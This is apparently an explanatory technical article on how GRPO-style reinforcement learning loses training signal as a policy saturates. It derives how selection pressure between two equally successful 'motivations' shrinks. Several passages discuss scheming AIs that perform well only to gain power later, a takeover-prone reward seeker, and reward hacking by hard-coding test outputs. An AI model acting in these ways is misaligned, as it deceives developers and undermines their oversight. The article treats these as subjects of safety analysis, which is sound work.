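# Vanishing policy-gradient signal when a reinforcement learning policy saturates on its tasks

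## How group-based reinforcement learning updates a model, and what it means to favor a motivation

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its actions and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of language models often use it on tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming exercises with test cases. In one popular family of algorithms, the model attempts each task several times, and the training signal comes from differences in score between the attempts. When the model succeeds at nearly every attempt, the scores rarely differ, so there is little training signal. For an engineer, this mostly means wasted computing power. It also matters for AI safety, because two models can earn the same scores for different reasons (one tries to solve the task, the other is after the score itself), and those reasons may lead to different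 behavior after training.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. It is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and it produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A rollout is one sampled response, or one full attempt at a longer task. In each training step, the policy answers every prompt in a batch G times, and the G rollouts for one prompt form a group. A checker gives each rollout a reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple rule that gives 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the better rollouts in each group more probable and the worse ones less probable, and the next step starts with the adjusted policy.

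The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, using 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Fixed rules compared mathematical answers with the known result, and a compiler ran code against test cases. Accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek also gave a second reward, of equal weight, for placing the reasoning between designated tags, so the total reward was not strictly 0 or 1. Once every rollout gets the format right, this second reward no longer affects the comparison within a group, because every rollout receives it.

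The mathematics behind the adjustment is the policy gradient. Write $\pi_\theta(o\mid q)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives response $o$ to prompt $q$, and $R(q,o)$ for the reward. Training tries to raise the average reward $J(\theta)$, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[(R(q,o)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big].$$

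The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes response $o$ more probable, and the bracket in front of it sets the size and sign of the step. The baseline $b$ leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as it does not depend on the response, because probabilities sum to one and so the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own responses is zero. A good baseline does greatly reduce the noise in the gradient. With $b=0$, the update makes every success more probable and failures have no effect. With $b$ near the policy's usual reward, the update also makes failures less probable.

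An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates the baseline with a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped that network and used the average reward of the group, with 64 rollouts per question in their own run. They called the method Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It gives rollout $i$ the advantage

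$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

and one prompt then contributes the update

$$g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q).$$

(The group mean contains the rollout's own reward, so it is not quite independent of the response. The discrepancy is harmless. Subtracting the group mean gives the same result as subtracting the mean of the other G − 1 rewards, up to a factor of (G − 1)/G, which the learning rate absorbs.)

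Liu and colleagues object to the division by the standard deviation. It gives extra weight to questions on which the rewards are nearly all 1 or nearly all 0, and so tilts training toward the very easy and the very hard. They object too to a second division in the original objective, by the length of each response, which softens the penalty on long wrong answers. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions and keeps

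$$A_i^{\text{Dr}}=R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G).$$

If five of the eight rollouts in a group succeed, and rewards are 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625. With $k$ successes in a group of $G$ rollouts, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which here is $\sqrt{15}/8\approx0.484$.

| Rollouts | Number | Dr. GRPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 5 | +0.375 | +0.775 |
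| Failures | 3 | −0.625 | −1.291 |

Each failure carries more weight than each success because there are fewer failures. Advantages in a group always sum to zero under either formula, and here 5 × 0.375 − 3 × 0.625 = 0.

When seven rollouts succeed instead of five, the single failure gets an advantage of −0.875 in Dr. GRPO and −2.65 in GRPO. GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies advantages by about 2.1 in the group with five successes and 3.0 in the group with seven. Liu and colleagues object to this uneven scaling. Bay and Yearick (2026) describe its effect on the whole update in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. For 0/1 rewards, $g$ is the difference between the average direction of the successful rollouts and that of the failed ones, multiplied by the group's standard deviation in GRPO and by the square of the standard deviation in Dr. GRPO.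 Both updates therefore weaken as a prompt becomes easy, but GRPO's weakens more slowly. Going from five successes to seven, the multiplier falls from 0.484 to 0.331 in GRPO and from 0.234 to 0.109 in Dr. GRPO.

Production versions add a clip and an optional KL penalty. The clip limits how far a token's probability can move while the algorithm reuses a batch, so it has no effect on the first update from fresh rollouts. The KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek weighted it at 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and at 0.001 for R1-Zero, and Liu and colleagues left it out. The penalty changes parameters whether or not rewards differ, so its effect is separate from the reward-driven update.

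The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and all of those tokens receive the same advantage. If a successful rollout opens with a remark about wanting to help the user, or about what the grader is likely to check, the update makes that remark more probable along with the algebra that produced the answer. Within a single rollout, the algorithm cannot separate the sentences that earned the reward from the rest. Only comparison across many rollouts can do that, and only if rollouts with the remark succeed more or less often than rollouts without it.

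### Motivations as shares of rollouts

The word "motivation" invites questions about what a model really wants, and the calculations can do without them. Here a motivation is a recurring pattern of reasoning or aims that can drive a rollout. Operationally it is a property that some rollouts have and others lack, so that at any moment the policy has a definite probability of producing a rollout with that property. Call two such motivations A and B, suppose that every rollout has one or the other, and let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be their shares. Training favors A over B if it tends to raise A's share at B's expense. The measure of this is selection pressure, the expected change that one update makes to the log-odds:

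$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\log\frac{m_A}{m_B}\right].$$

The expectation is over the random sampling of rollouts. Log-odds are a better scale than shares because a share must level off as it nears 0 or 1, even under a constant push, while log-odds need not. On the log-odds scale, a change from 1% to 2% is about as large as a change from 98% to 99%.

The simplest policy with two motivations shows how advantages turn into selection pressure. Let it first pick A or B, with the log-odds $z=\log(m_A/m_B)$ as its one adjustable parameter, and then attempt the task with a success rate that depends on the pick and stays fixed. Raising $z$ a little changes $\log m_A$ at the rate $m_B$ and $\log m_B$ at the rate $-m_A$. Put these into the update formula, use the fact that the advantages sum to zero, and the shares cancel. With learning rate $\eta$,

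$$\Delta z=\frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{i\,\in\,A}A_i .$$

The log-odds move by the learning rate times the total advantage of A's rollouts, divided by the group size. Suppose that in the group of eight above, A drove three of the five successes and one of the three failures. Its total advantage under Dr. GRPO is 3 × 0.375 − 0.625 = 0.5, and $z$ rises by 0.0625η; under GRPO it rises by 0.129η. This change from a single group is weak evidence that A succeeds more often. If motivation had nothing to do with success, randomly assigning the motivation labels to the same eight rollouts would often produce a push of that size in one direction or the other. Averaged over all such assignments, the push would be zero because the advantages sum to zero. Selection pressure is nonzero only if the two motivations succeed at different rates.

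The toy policy isolates the part of the change that comes from reward and leaves out several complications of real training. A real network has billions of parameters instead of one. An update on one prompt shifts the policy on others, and the shares can differ from prompt to prompt. Someone also has to do the labeling, usually by reading the model's written reasoning, which may not accurately describe what produced the answer.

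### Why several motivations can earn the same reward

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for its final answers and did not constrain the content of the reasoning that led to them. Any motivation that reliably leads to a correct answer does equally well under such a checker. Different motivations can even produce the same behavior. In *On “slack” in training (Section 1.5 of “Scheming AIs”)*, Carlsmith (2023) gives the example of a developer who rewards an agent for collecting gold coins in environments where coins are the only gold things. An agent that wants gold things in general collects exactly as many coins as one that wants gold coins, and the two would behave differently only in an environment that also contained other gold things, such as gold cupcakes. The full work, *Scheming AIs* (2023), gives a similar example about time, in which an agent that wants to "maximize gold coins in the next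 ten minutes" and one that wants to "maximize gold coins over all time" can earn the same reward if the reward always arrives after ten minutes.

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a case that closely fits the training loop above. One imagined agent wants high reward on the whole episode, while another cares only about the return on its current action, the sum of the rewards that follow it. Language-model training usually gives a single reward at the end, so (leaving discounting aside) the return on every action equals the reward on the episode, and the two agents behave identically. They would still pose different risks. The essay rates the second as less likely to attempt a takeover, since it is nearly impossible to seize control with one action.

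Motivations that training does not distinguish may still lead to different behavior later. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on predicting AI motivations from what training selects for, uses the example of reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the developers did not intend, such as hard-coding the outputs that a test expects. A model might hack the same test out of a general drive for reward or from a bundle of narrow habits that fit the training tasks. A more capable successor with the general drive could look for reward in ways nobody has yet seen, while the narrow habits would be unlikely to carry over to anything so novel. As the essay acknowledges, its behavioral selection model leaves out reflection, the effect of an AI's thinking about its own aims, which might turn out to be the main source of AI motivations. Selection by reward, which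 the formulas above describe, is therefore one of several influences on motivation.

### Slack

Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean the room that training leaves for models that earn less than the maximum reward. He compares a low-slack process to a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind on profits, and a high-slack one to a firm whose staff can drink martinis at lunch so long as they make some money some of the time. When slack is low, the fact that a model would earn less than it could is a strong reason to expect that training will not produce it, but this reason weakens as slack increases. Carlsmith admits that he cannot make the notion much more precise and that it may mislead.

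Even so, low slack in the gold-coin example counts against only some motivations. An agent that sometimes chases red things, or dawdles before going for the coins, collects fewer coins, but an agent that wants gold in general does not. Carlsmith calls the goals that survive "max reward goal targets", meaning goals whose pursuit goes very closely with reward on the inputs the model actually receives. The developer's intended goal is one of these and so is reward itself, but a mistaken goal can be one too if training never includes an input that would expose it. Changing the inputs can separate these goals. If a cupcake is easier to reach than the coin and training still rewards only coins, the agent that goes for the cupcake loses reward. More pressure on the old inputs cannot separate them, because the two motivations succeed equally often there. In the notation above, the expected change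 in log-odds from reward is zero, and it stays zero with a higher learning rate or a longer run. Something other than reward may still favor one goal over another. Carlsmith suggests simplicity, if gradient descent happens to favor goals that are simpler to represent.

Exact ties are probably less common. Carlsmith expects a schemer, an AI that performs well in training only as a route to later power, to spend some effort on the extra reasoning this requires, which could slightly lower its performance. He also allows that a long-term goal could be simpler to hold, freeing some capacity for the task. These differences might be very small, in which case slack matters a great deal, because the outcome depends on how sensitive training is to them.

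In group-based training, that sensitivity changes as the policy improves. Suppose that motivation A fails on 1% of attempts and motivation B on 2%, and that the policy uses them equally often. Almost nine in ten groups of eight rollouts will contain only successes, and those groups produce no reward-driven update. Developers can discard them and sample more prompts until the batch is full of groups with both outcomes, which is called dynamic sampling. A is still better by the checker's standard, since it fails half as often as B. Does training still favor A over B once nearly every rollout succeeds?

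## Why a group with identical rewards produces no update

When all eight rollouts in a group succeed, the mean reward is 1 and each advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. The advantages are also zero when all eight fail (0 − 0 = 0), or when all rollouts share any other reward c, because the mean is then c. Dr. GRPO uses this difference as the advantage, but GRPO also divides it by the group's standard deviation, which is zero too. Because 0/0 is undefined, *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual implementations and sets the advantage to zero. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a small constant δ to the denominator, which gives 0/δ = 0.

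The group's update is then a sum of zeros, whatever the rollouts contain. Suppose all eight rollouts succeed, three driven by motivation A and five by motivation B. The log-odds of A against B change by η/8 times the total advantage of A's rollouts. That total is zero, so the log-odds stay the same. The result is also the same if A drives all eight successes, or if all eight rollouts fail.

A group with identical rewards produces no update even when training takes several clipped steps on the same batch. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove in *ExTra* that the clipped objective for such a group is zero for every setting of the parameters, so its gradient is zero at every step.

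### The update from a mixed group

Bay and Yearick's result for 0/1 rewards takes only a few lines of algebra. Write $s_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$ for the direction in parameter space that makes rollout $i$ more probable. Statisticians call it the score vector, a name that has nothing to do with the checker's scores. Let $k$ of the $G$ rollouts succeed, with $0<k<G$, and let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the mean score vectors of the successes and the failures. The mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, so GRPO's two advantages are

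$$A_+=\frac{1-k/G}{\sigma}=\frac{G-k}{G\sigma},\qquad A_-=\frac{0-k/G}{\sigma}=-\frac{k}{G\sigma}.$$

The $k$ successes contribute $kA_+\bar s_+$ to the sum, and the $G-k$ failures contribute $(G-k)A_-\bar s_-$. Since $k(G-k)=G^2\sigma^2$, these two terms simplify to $G\sigma\,\bar s_+$ and $-G\sigma\,\bar s_-$. Dividing their sum by $G$ gives

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-).$$

Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by $\sigma$, so its update is $\sigma^2(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$. For a group of eight, the numbers are as follows.

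| Successes k | GRPO advantage of each success | GRPO advantage of each failure | GRPO factor σ | Dr. GRPO factor σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.646 | −0.378 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 2 | +1.732 | −0.577 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 3 | +1.291 | −0.775 | 0.484 | 0.234 |
| 4 | +1.000 | −1.000 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 5 | +0.775 | −1.291 | 0.484 | 0.234 |
| 6 | +0.577 | −1.732 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
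| 7 | +0.378 | −2.646 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The factor drops abruptly at the end of the table. In GRPO, it is still 0.331 with one failure left, about two-thirds of its maximum, and zero with no failures. A policy close to saturation therefore gets no update from most groups and a substantial update from the few that contain a failure.

Bay and Yearick describe σ as the length of the update. This is exact for their one-parameter policy, where $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ always equals 1. In a real network, this difference is a vector whose length varies from group to group. When only one rollout fails, $\bar s_-$ is the score vector of that response.

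Bay and Yearick state that the identity also requires rewards of 0 or 1 and applies only to the first update from fresh rollouts. On later steps with the same batch, each token's term is multiplied by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clipping removes some tokens altogether. Under the rule Zhou and colleagues give, a token drops out once its probability has risen by more than a fraction ε if its advantage is positive, or fallen by more than that fraction if its advantage is negative. A single factor can then no longer describe the group. The original GRPO's division by response length is easier to accommodate, because each score vector can be divided by the length of its response before averaging. Equal rewards give zero whether or not any of these conditions hold.

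### Weak reinforcement of successes, strong penalties for rare failures

In terms of the group's own success fraction $\bar r=k/G$, GRPO's advantages are

$$A_+=\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar r}{\bar r}},\qquad A_-=-\sqrt{\frac{\bar r}{1-\bar r}}.$$

As $\bar r$ approaches 1, the advantage of each success shrinks toward zero, while the negative advantage of each failure grows without bound. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), GRPO penalizes a wrong answer more than it reinforces a correct one once $\bar r$ exceeds one half. Zhou and colleagues saw this pattern when training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on competition problems. As accuracy rose, most advantages were just above zero, and the increasingly rare failures had large negative ones.

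In a group of size G, the highest success fraction that still leaves a failure is (G − 1)/G, so a failure's advantage can't go below −√(G − 1), which is −2.65 for a group of eight and −3.87 for a group of sixteen. The asymmetry between successes and failures doesn't depend on GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group of eight with one failure, the failure's advantage is seven times as large in magnitude as each success's in Dr. GRPO as well, because subtracting the group mean makes the advantages sum to zero.

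For two motivations, this means that a single failure can move the log-odds noticeably. Take a group with four rollouts from A and four from B in which one of B's rollouts fails. A's four successes have a total advantage of 4 × 0.378 = 1.51, and the log-odds of A rise by 0.189η. If one of A's rollouts had failed instead, the log-odds would have fallen by the same amount. The update is the same whatever caused the failure. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) describes a similar problem for weak policies, where GRPO gives a very large weight to a rollout that gets the right answer by luck. Near the ceiling, the equivalent is a good solution that ran into the length limit, or a correct answer that the checker parsed incorrectly. Such accidents may well make up a growing share of the remaining failures as the policy improves.

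### How often every rollout gets the same reward

Rollouts for one prompt are independent draws from the same policy, so all G succeed with probability $p^G$ and all G fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The two events exclude each other, and the probability of a zero-variance group is

$$D(p,G)=p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate p | Zero-variance groups, G = 8 | Zero-variance groups, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
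| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.9 | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| 0.99 | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| 0.999 | 99.2% | 98.4% |

At a success rate of 0.999, about one group in 125 is mixed when G is 8 and one in 63 when G is 16, but the larger group uses twice as many rollouts. Failures are so rare at this level that nearly every one falls in a different group, so a thousand rollouts yield about one mixed group at either group size. Each of R1-Zero's training steps used 512 rollouts. If every question had a success rate of 0.999, a batch of that size would contain no failure about 60% of the time, and that training step would have no reward-driven update.

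The formula applies to one prompt at a time. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that applying it to the average success rate of a whole training set underestimates the share of zero-variance groups. D is a convex function of p, so by Jensen's inequality its average over prompts is at least its value at the average success rate. Suppose the policy always solves half of the prompts and solves the other half 80% of the time. The average success rate is 90%, for which the formula gives 43% at G = 8. The true share of zero-variance groups is 58%, because every group from the always-solved half has zero variance. Nie and colleagues measured a gap of this kind in training data, where success rates tend to cluster near 0% and 100%.

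Rollouts drawn separately from a fixed policy on a fixed prompt are independent, even if they all fail in similar ways. Zhou and colleagues caution that independence is a simplification because rollouts for one question tend to fail alike. Their caution doesn't hold in this case, but it does apply to a success rate pooled over several prompts, and the example above shows how large the error can be.

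### Zero updates, small average updates and a zero gradient

When people say that a saturated prompt "has no gradient", they may mean that the update from one sampled group is zero, that the average update over many groups is small, or that the gradient of the true success rate is zero. These claims hold under different conditions, and which of them holds affects whether training can still favor one motivation over another.

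The update from a sampled group is zero whenever all its rewards are identical, which can happen at any success rate. Even a policy that succeeds half the time will occasionally succeed on all eight attempts in a group.

The average update depends on the true gradient $\nabla_\theta p$, which one can write in terms of failures alone. The failure rate 1 − p is the sum of the probabilities of all the wrong responses, so its gradient is the failure rate times the average score vector of a failure. The success rate moves the opposite way:

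$$\nabla_\theta p=-(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[\,s\mid\text{failure}\,].$$

As long as the score vectors stay bounded, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the failure rate. Dr. GRPO's average update is exactly (G − 1)/G times this gradient, even though unanimous groups contribute nothing. By the identity, each mixed group's update is σ² times $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$. Among groups with a given mix of outcomes, $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ averages $\nabla_\theta p/[p(1-p)]$. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) gives the average of σ² over all groups, including the unanimous ones, as p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G. Multiplying the two averages cancels p(1 − p). As the policy improves, mixed groups become rarer, but the contrast between their successes and failures grows relative to $\nabla_\theta p$ by just enough to compensate. GRPO's average update for a single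 prompt has the same direction and differs only in size.

In Bay and Yearick's one-parameter policy, with the log-odds of success as the parameter and a group size G of 8, GRPO's average step is 0.464 at p = 0.5 and 0.026 at p = 0.99, about 18 times smaller. At p = 0.99, the step is zero in 92.3% of groups and 0.331 in most of the others. Dr. GRPO's average step falls from 0.219 to 0.0087, about 25 times smaller. When p is close to 1, both averages are roughly proportional to the failure rate, and GRPO's is about three times larger. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the total weight on successes, which equals the total weight on failures, as √(p(1 − p)) for GRPO and p(1 − p) for the version that subtracts only the mean. These expressions are correct when p is the fraction of successes in the sampled group. If p is instead the true success rate of 0.99, the first expression gives 0.0995,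 nearly four times GRPO's actual average. Bay and Yearick warn that, for this reason, their large-group approximation, which has the same form, breaks down when p is near 0 or 1.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of its reward is small, even if the average reward is far below its maximum. The Adam optimizer does not fix this, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with little variation in reward still contributes almost nothing compared with the other prompts.

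Saturation makes the true gradient exactly zero only when the success rate p is 1 or 0, because there are then no failures to remove or no successes to reinforce. A language model gives every possible token some positive probability, so p cannot reach 1 while a wrong response exists, unless the sampler excludes improbable tokens. The gradient for an individual parameter can also be zero at success rates in between, if changing that parameter does not change how often the policy succeeds. For example, if two motivations are equally successful, the gradient for the log-odds between them is zero at a success rate of 50% as well as at 99.9%, so saturation is not the cause.

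A prompt with a success rate of 0.999 gives a mixed group about once in every 125 groups sampled, and those rare groups supply its entire average update. Practical advice tends to blur the distinction between a single group that produces no update and a prompt that never produces one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, sensibly recommends logging the share of zero-variance groups from the first step, but it also says that "when groups stop disagreeing, learning has stopped". *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) says that prompts which are too easy contribute nothing to learning. Both statements are correct for groups in which every rollout succeeded, but wrong for a prompt that still occasionally gives a mixed group.

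### The zero comes from the baseline

An all-success group is not useless to every policy-gradient method. The update vanishes because GRPO compares each reward with the mean of its own group. Nie and colleagues compare it with a fixed number instead, using the advantage

$$A_i=2R_i-1,$$

which is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. They call this the sign advantage, and it amounts to a constant baseline of 0.5 with the result doubled. In a group of eight successes the update is now the mean of the eight score vectors, and it makes all eight responses more probable. In Nie and colleagues' runs with groups of four, this change also produced much more accurate models.

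The baseline is constant, so the sign advantage's average update is exactly $2\nabla_\theta p$. Dr. GRPO's average update points in the same direction, but the two methods differ in which groups supply it. Nie and colleagues show that all-failure groups contribute $(1-p)^{G-1}\nabla_\theta p$, which on average raises the chance that at least one of G attempts succeeds. By the same calculation, all-success groups contribute $p^{G-1}\nabla_\theta p$, which raises the chance that all G succeed. At p = 0.99 and G = 8, all-success groups make up 92% of the groups and supply about 47% of the sign advantage's average update.

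Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, studies models that earn reward for agreeing with their own majority vote, with two possible answers and three samples per problem. With no baseline, the contributions of two-to-one splits cancel on average, so the whole average update comes from unanimous groups. With a group-mean baseline, unanimous groups contribute nothing, so the whole update comes from the splits. The average updates are still proportional. The group-mean update is 2/3 of the no-baseline update, and the GRPO update is √2 times the no-baseline update.

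An update from a group with identical rewards may carry no information about which motivation works better. Suppose motivations A and B each have a share of one half, and five rollouts in an all-success group happen to come from A. The sign advantage raises the log-odds of A by 0.125η because A came up more often than expected. If B had come up five times instead, the log-odds of A would have fallen by the same amount. GRPO leaves the log-odds unchanged in both cases.

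Using the mean of the other G − 1 rewards as the baseline, instead of the group mean, does not help, although Aphale and Liu count this leave-one-out baseline among those that partly mask the problem. If all rewards are equal, the mean of the others is the same, so the advantage is still zero. PPO gets its baseline from a separate value network, so its advantages can be nonzero even when all rewards are equal. If the network predicts an average reward of 0.97 and all eight rollouts earn 1, each rollout gets an advantage of about 0.03.

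### What changes the parameters when advantages are zero

A saturated prompt's success rate and mix of motivations can still change, because groups with differing rewards on other prompts in the batch update the same network. Several other parts of the training procedure do not use the advantage.

One of these is the KL penalty. As Zhou and colleagues write it, the penalty pushes each sampled token's log-probability with weight −β(1 − u), where β is the penalty's coefficient and u is the token's probability under the reference copy of the model divided by its current probability. If training has doubled a token's probability, u is 0.5. With the coefficient of 0.04 that DeepSeek used in *DeepSeekMath*, the weight is then −0.02, compared with +0.378 for a success in a group of eight with one failure. With the 0.001 used for R1-Zero, it is −0.0005. The push is small, but it acts on every group.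 If the policy has moved from A toward B since the developers made the reference copy, the penalty pulls it back toward A even when every rollout succeeds.

An entropy bonus adds a term that favors less predictable output. Hu and colleagues set its coefficient and the KL coefficient to zero in their main experiments, so only the advantages and the optimizer can change the policy. Ding adds a bonus for spreading answers evenly across a batch and finds, in a simplified model, that a large enough weight counteracts the drift toward a single answer. This bonus would also act on a fully saturated policy, and it could raise the share of a rarer motivation if it applied to the text that shows the motivation.

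The optimizer also keeps changing the parameters after the gradient becomes zero. AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, steps along a running average of past gradients, called momentum, and shrinks all weights slightly at every step, which is called weight decay. Yang (2026) calculates in *ANCORA* that if the gradient suddenly becomes zero, the running average loses a tenth of its size per step with the usual settings, and the remaining movement adds up to about nine or ten ordinary steps. Weight decay continues for as long as training runs. Yang applies this to individual groups with zero advantage, but the optimizer uses the gradient of the whole batch, so pure momentum steps occur only when every group in the batch has identical rewards. These steps add no new information because they continue in the direction set by the last informative batches. Aphale and Liu suspect that momentum and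 weight decay further degraded a coding model whose success rate had already fallen to 2%. This remains a conjecture because their ablations varied the KL penalty and the smoothing of training labels, but not the optimizer.

Rewards with more than two values can break the tie. Suppose that all eight answers are correct and that a length penalty takes 0.01 off the reward of one long response. Dr. GRPO gives that response an advantage of −0.00875 and each of the others +0.00125. GRPO divides these by the standard deviation, 0.0033, and gives −2.65 and +0.378. These are the advantages it would assign if the long response had been wrong, as long as the constant in the denominator is much smaller than the standard deviation.

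*Prism-GRPO* (2026), which adds a graded quality term to the success reward when training robot-control models, reports the same effect. In groups where every attempt has the same outcome, standard normalization largely cancels the weight the developers chose for that term. Training was more stable with a leave-one-out baseline, which preserves the weight. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by adding their bonus for novel correct solutions after the normalization. In an all-success group, this bonus is then the only reward signal, and the developers still control its size.

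A graded reward has to measure something worth training for. In Yang's exploratory runs on formal verification, where the model writes programs with machine-checked proofs, partial credit for features such as well-formed code blocks repeatedly made the final model worse. When every response in a group fails, such credit ranks some above others even though the verifier rejected them all. Yang did not run matched comparisons and offers the lesson only as a design principle.

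Such a tie-breaker can also favor one motivation over another that succeeds equally often. If B's rollouts tend to be longer than A's, even a slight length penalty favors A in groups where every rollout succeeds. Training could therefore select against the schemer that Carlsmith describes, which spends some of its reasoning on gaining power later, even if it never fails a task.

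## The expected pressure between two motivations as success approaches one

If the checker gives a reward of only 0 or 1, with no length penalty or quality bonus to break ties, training can separate two motivations only by how often they fail. Near saturation, both fail rarely. The update formulas above determine how much pressure remains between them. The calculation is elementary and does not come from a published paper.

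### A single choice between A and B

Let motivation A drive a rollout with probability $w$, and motivation B with probability $1-w$. A's rollouts fail at the rate $e_A$ and B's at the rate $e_B$, so the policy's overall failure rate is

$$1-p=w\,e_A+(1-w)\,e_B .$$

As in the earlier toy policy, training adjusts only the log-odds $z=\log\frac{w}{1-w}$, and the two failure rates stay fixed. A sampled group changes $z$ by η/G times the total advantage of A's rollouts, so we need the average contribution of one rollout.

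A rollout contributes only if A drives it, which happens with probability $w$, and its average reward is then $1-e_A$. If the baseline were the true success rate $p$, the average contribution would be $w(1-e_A-p)$. Substituting the overall failure rate turns $1-e_A-p$ into $(1-w)(e_B-e_A)$. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean instead, which contains the rollout's own reward and so shrinks the result by (G − 1)/G. The selection pressure is

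$$S_{\text{Dr}}=\eta\,\frac{G-1}{G}\,w(1-w)(e_B-e_A).$$

If A and B fail equally often, the expected pressure between them is exactly zero for any success rate, group size, or mix of the two. On average, an equally rewarded motivation therefore keeps its share just as well in the middle of training as at saturation, although sampling noise moves the shares in both cases.

If the failure rates differ, training favors the motivation that fails less, in proportion to the absolute gap between the rates rather than their ratio. Failure rates of 15% and 5% differ by 10 percentage points. Rates of 0.15% and 0.05% have the same ratio but differ by only 0.1 points, so the pressure is a hundred times weaker.

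The gap between the two motivations' failure rates must shrink to zero as success approaches one. For a given overall failure rate, pressure toward A is greatest when B accounts for every failure. Then $(1-w)e_B=1-p$, and the pressure is $\eta\frac{G-1}{G}w(1-p)$. At a success rate of 99.9% with equal shares, the pressure cannot exceed 0.0005η per group, however different the two motivations are.

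The factor $w(1-w)$ also makes the pressure weak when either motivation is rare, because few groups then contain rollouts from both. The factor is 0.25 at equal shares and 0.0099 when A drives 1% of rollouts.

### The same choice under GRPO

In a mixed group, GRPO's update is the group's standard deviation σ times the contrast between successes and failures. For the single parameter $z$, this contrast is A's share of the successes minus A's share of the failures. The successes in a group are independent draws from all the successes the policy can produce, however many there are, so A's expected share of them is $w(1-e_A)/p$. Its expected share of the failures is $we_A/(1-p)$. Hence in any mixed group the expected contrast is

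$$\frac{w(1-e_A)}{p}-\frac{we_A}{1-p}=\frac{w(1-w)(e_B-e_A)}{p(1-p)} .$$

The expected contrast does not depend on the number of successes, so it multiplies the average of σ over all groups, with unanimous groups counting as zero:

$$S_{\text{GRPO}}=\eta\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma]\,\frac{w(1-w)(e_B-e_A)}{p(1-p)} .$$

Bay and Yearick give $\mathbb{E}[\sigma]$ as an exact binomial sum, which approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for large groups. If that approximation held when $p$ is close to one, GRPO would keep much more pressure than Dr. GRPO. If both failure rates fell tenfold, the gap between them would also fall tenfold, but the denominator $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ would fall by a factor of about 3.2, so the pressure would fall only about 3.2-fold.

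The approximation fails once G(1 − p), the expected number of failures in a group, drops below one. Almost every mixed group then has exactly one failure. Such groups occur with probability close to G(1 − p), and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so $\mathbb{E}[\sigma]$ is about $\sqrt{G-1}\,(1-p)$. The failure rate cancels, leaving

$$S_{\text{GRPO}}\approx\eta\sqrt{G-1}\;w(1-w)(e_B-e_A).$$

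The pressure is linear in the gap, as in Dr. GRPO, but larger by the constant factor $G/\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 4.1 for groups of sixteen.

Suppose each group has sixteen samples, A and B have equal shares, and their failure rates are 0.5% and 1.5%, so the overall success rate is 99%. A accounts for 50.25% of the successes and 25% of the failures, which makes the contrast 0.2525. The average standard deviation is 0.0370, so the push on A's log-odds is 0.0093η per sampled group. If both failure rates are ten times lower, the contrast barely changes, at 0.2503, but the average standard deviation falls to 0.00385 and the push to 0.00096η.

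| Failure rates of A and B | Dr. GRPO push (in units of η) | GRPO push | GRPO push by the square-root law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 0.0234 | 0.0712 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5% and 1.5% | 0.00234 | 0.0093 | 0.0251 |
| 0.05% and 0.15% | 0.000234 | 0.00096 | 0.0079 |
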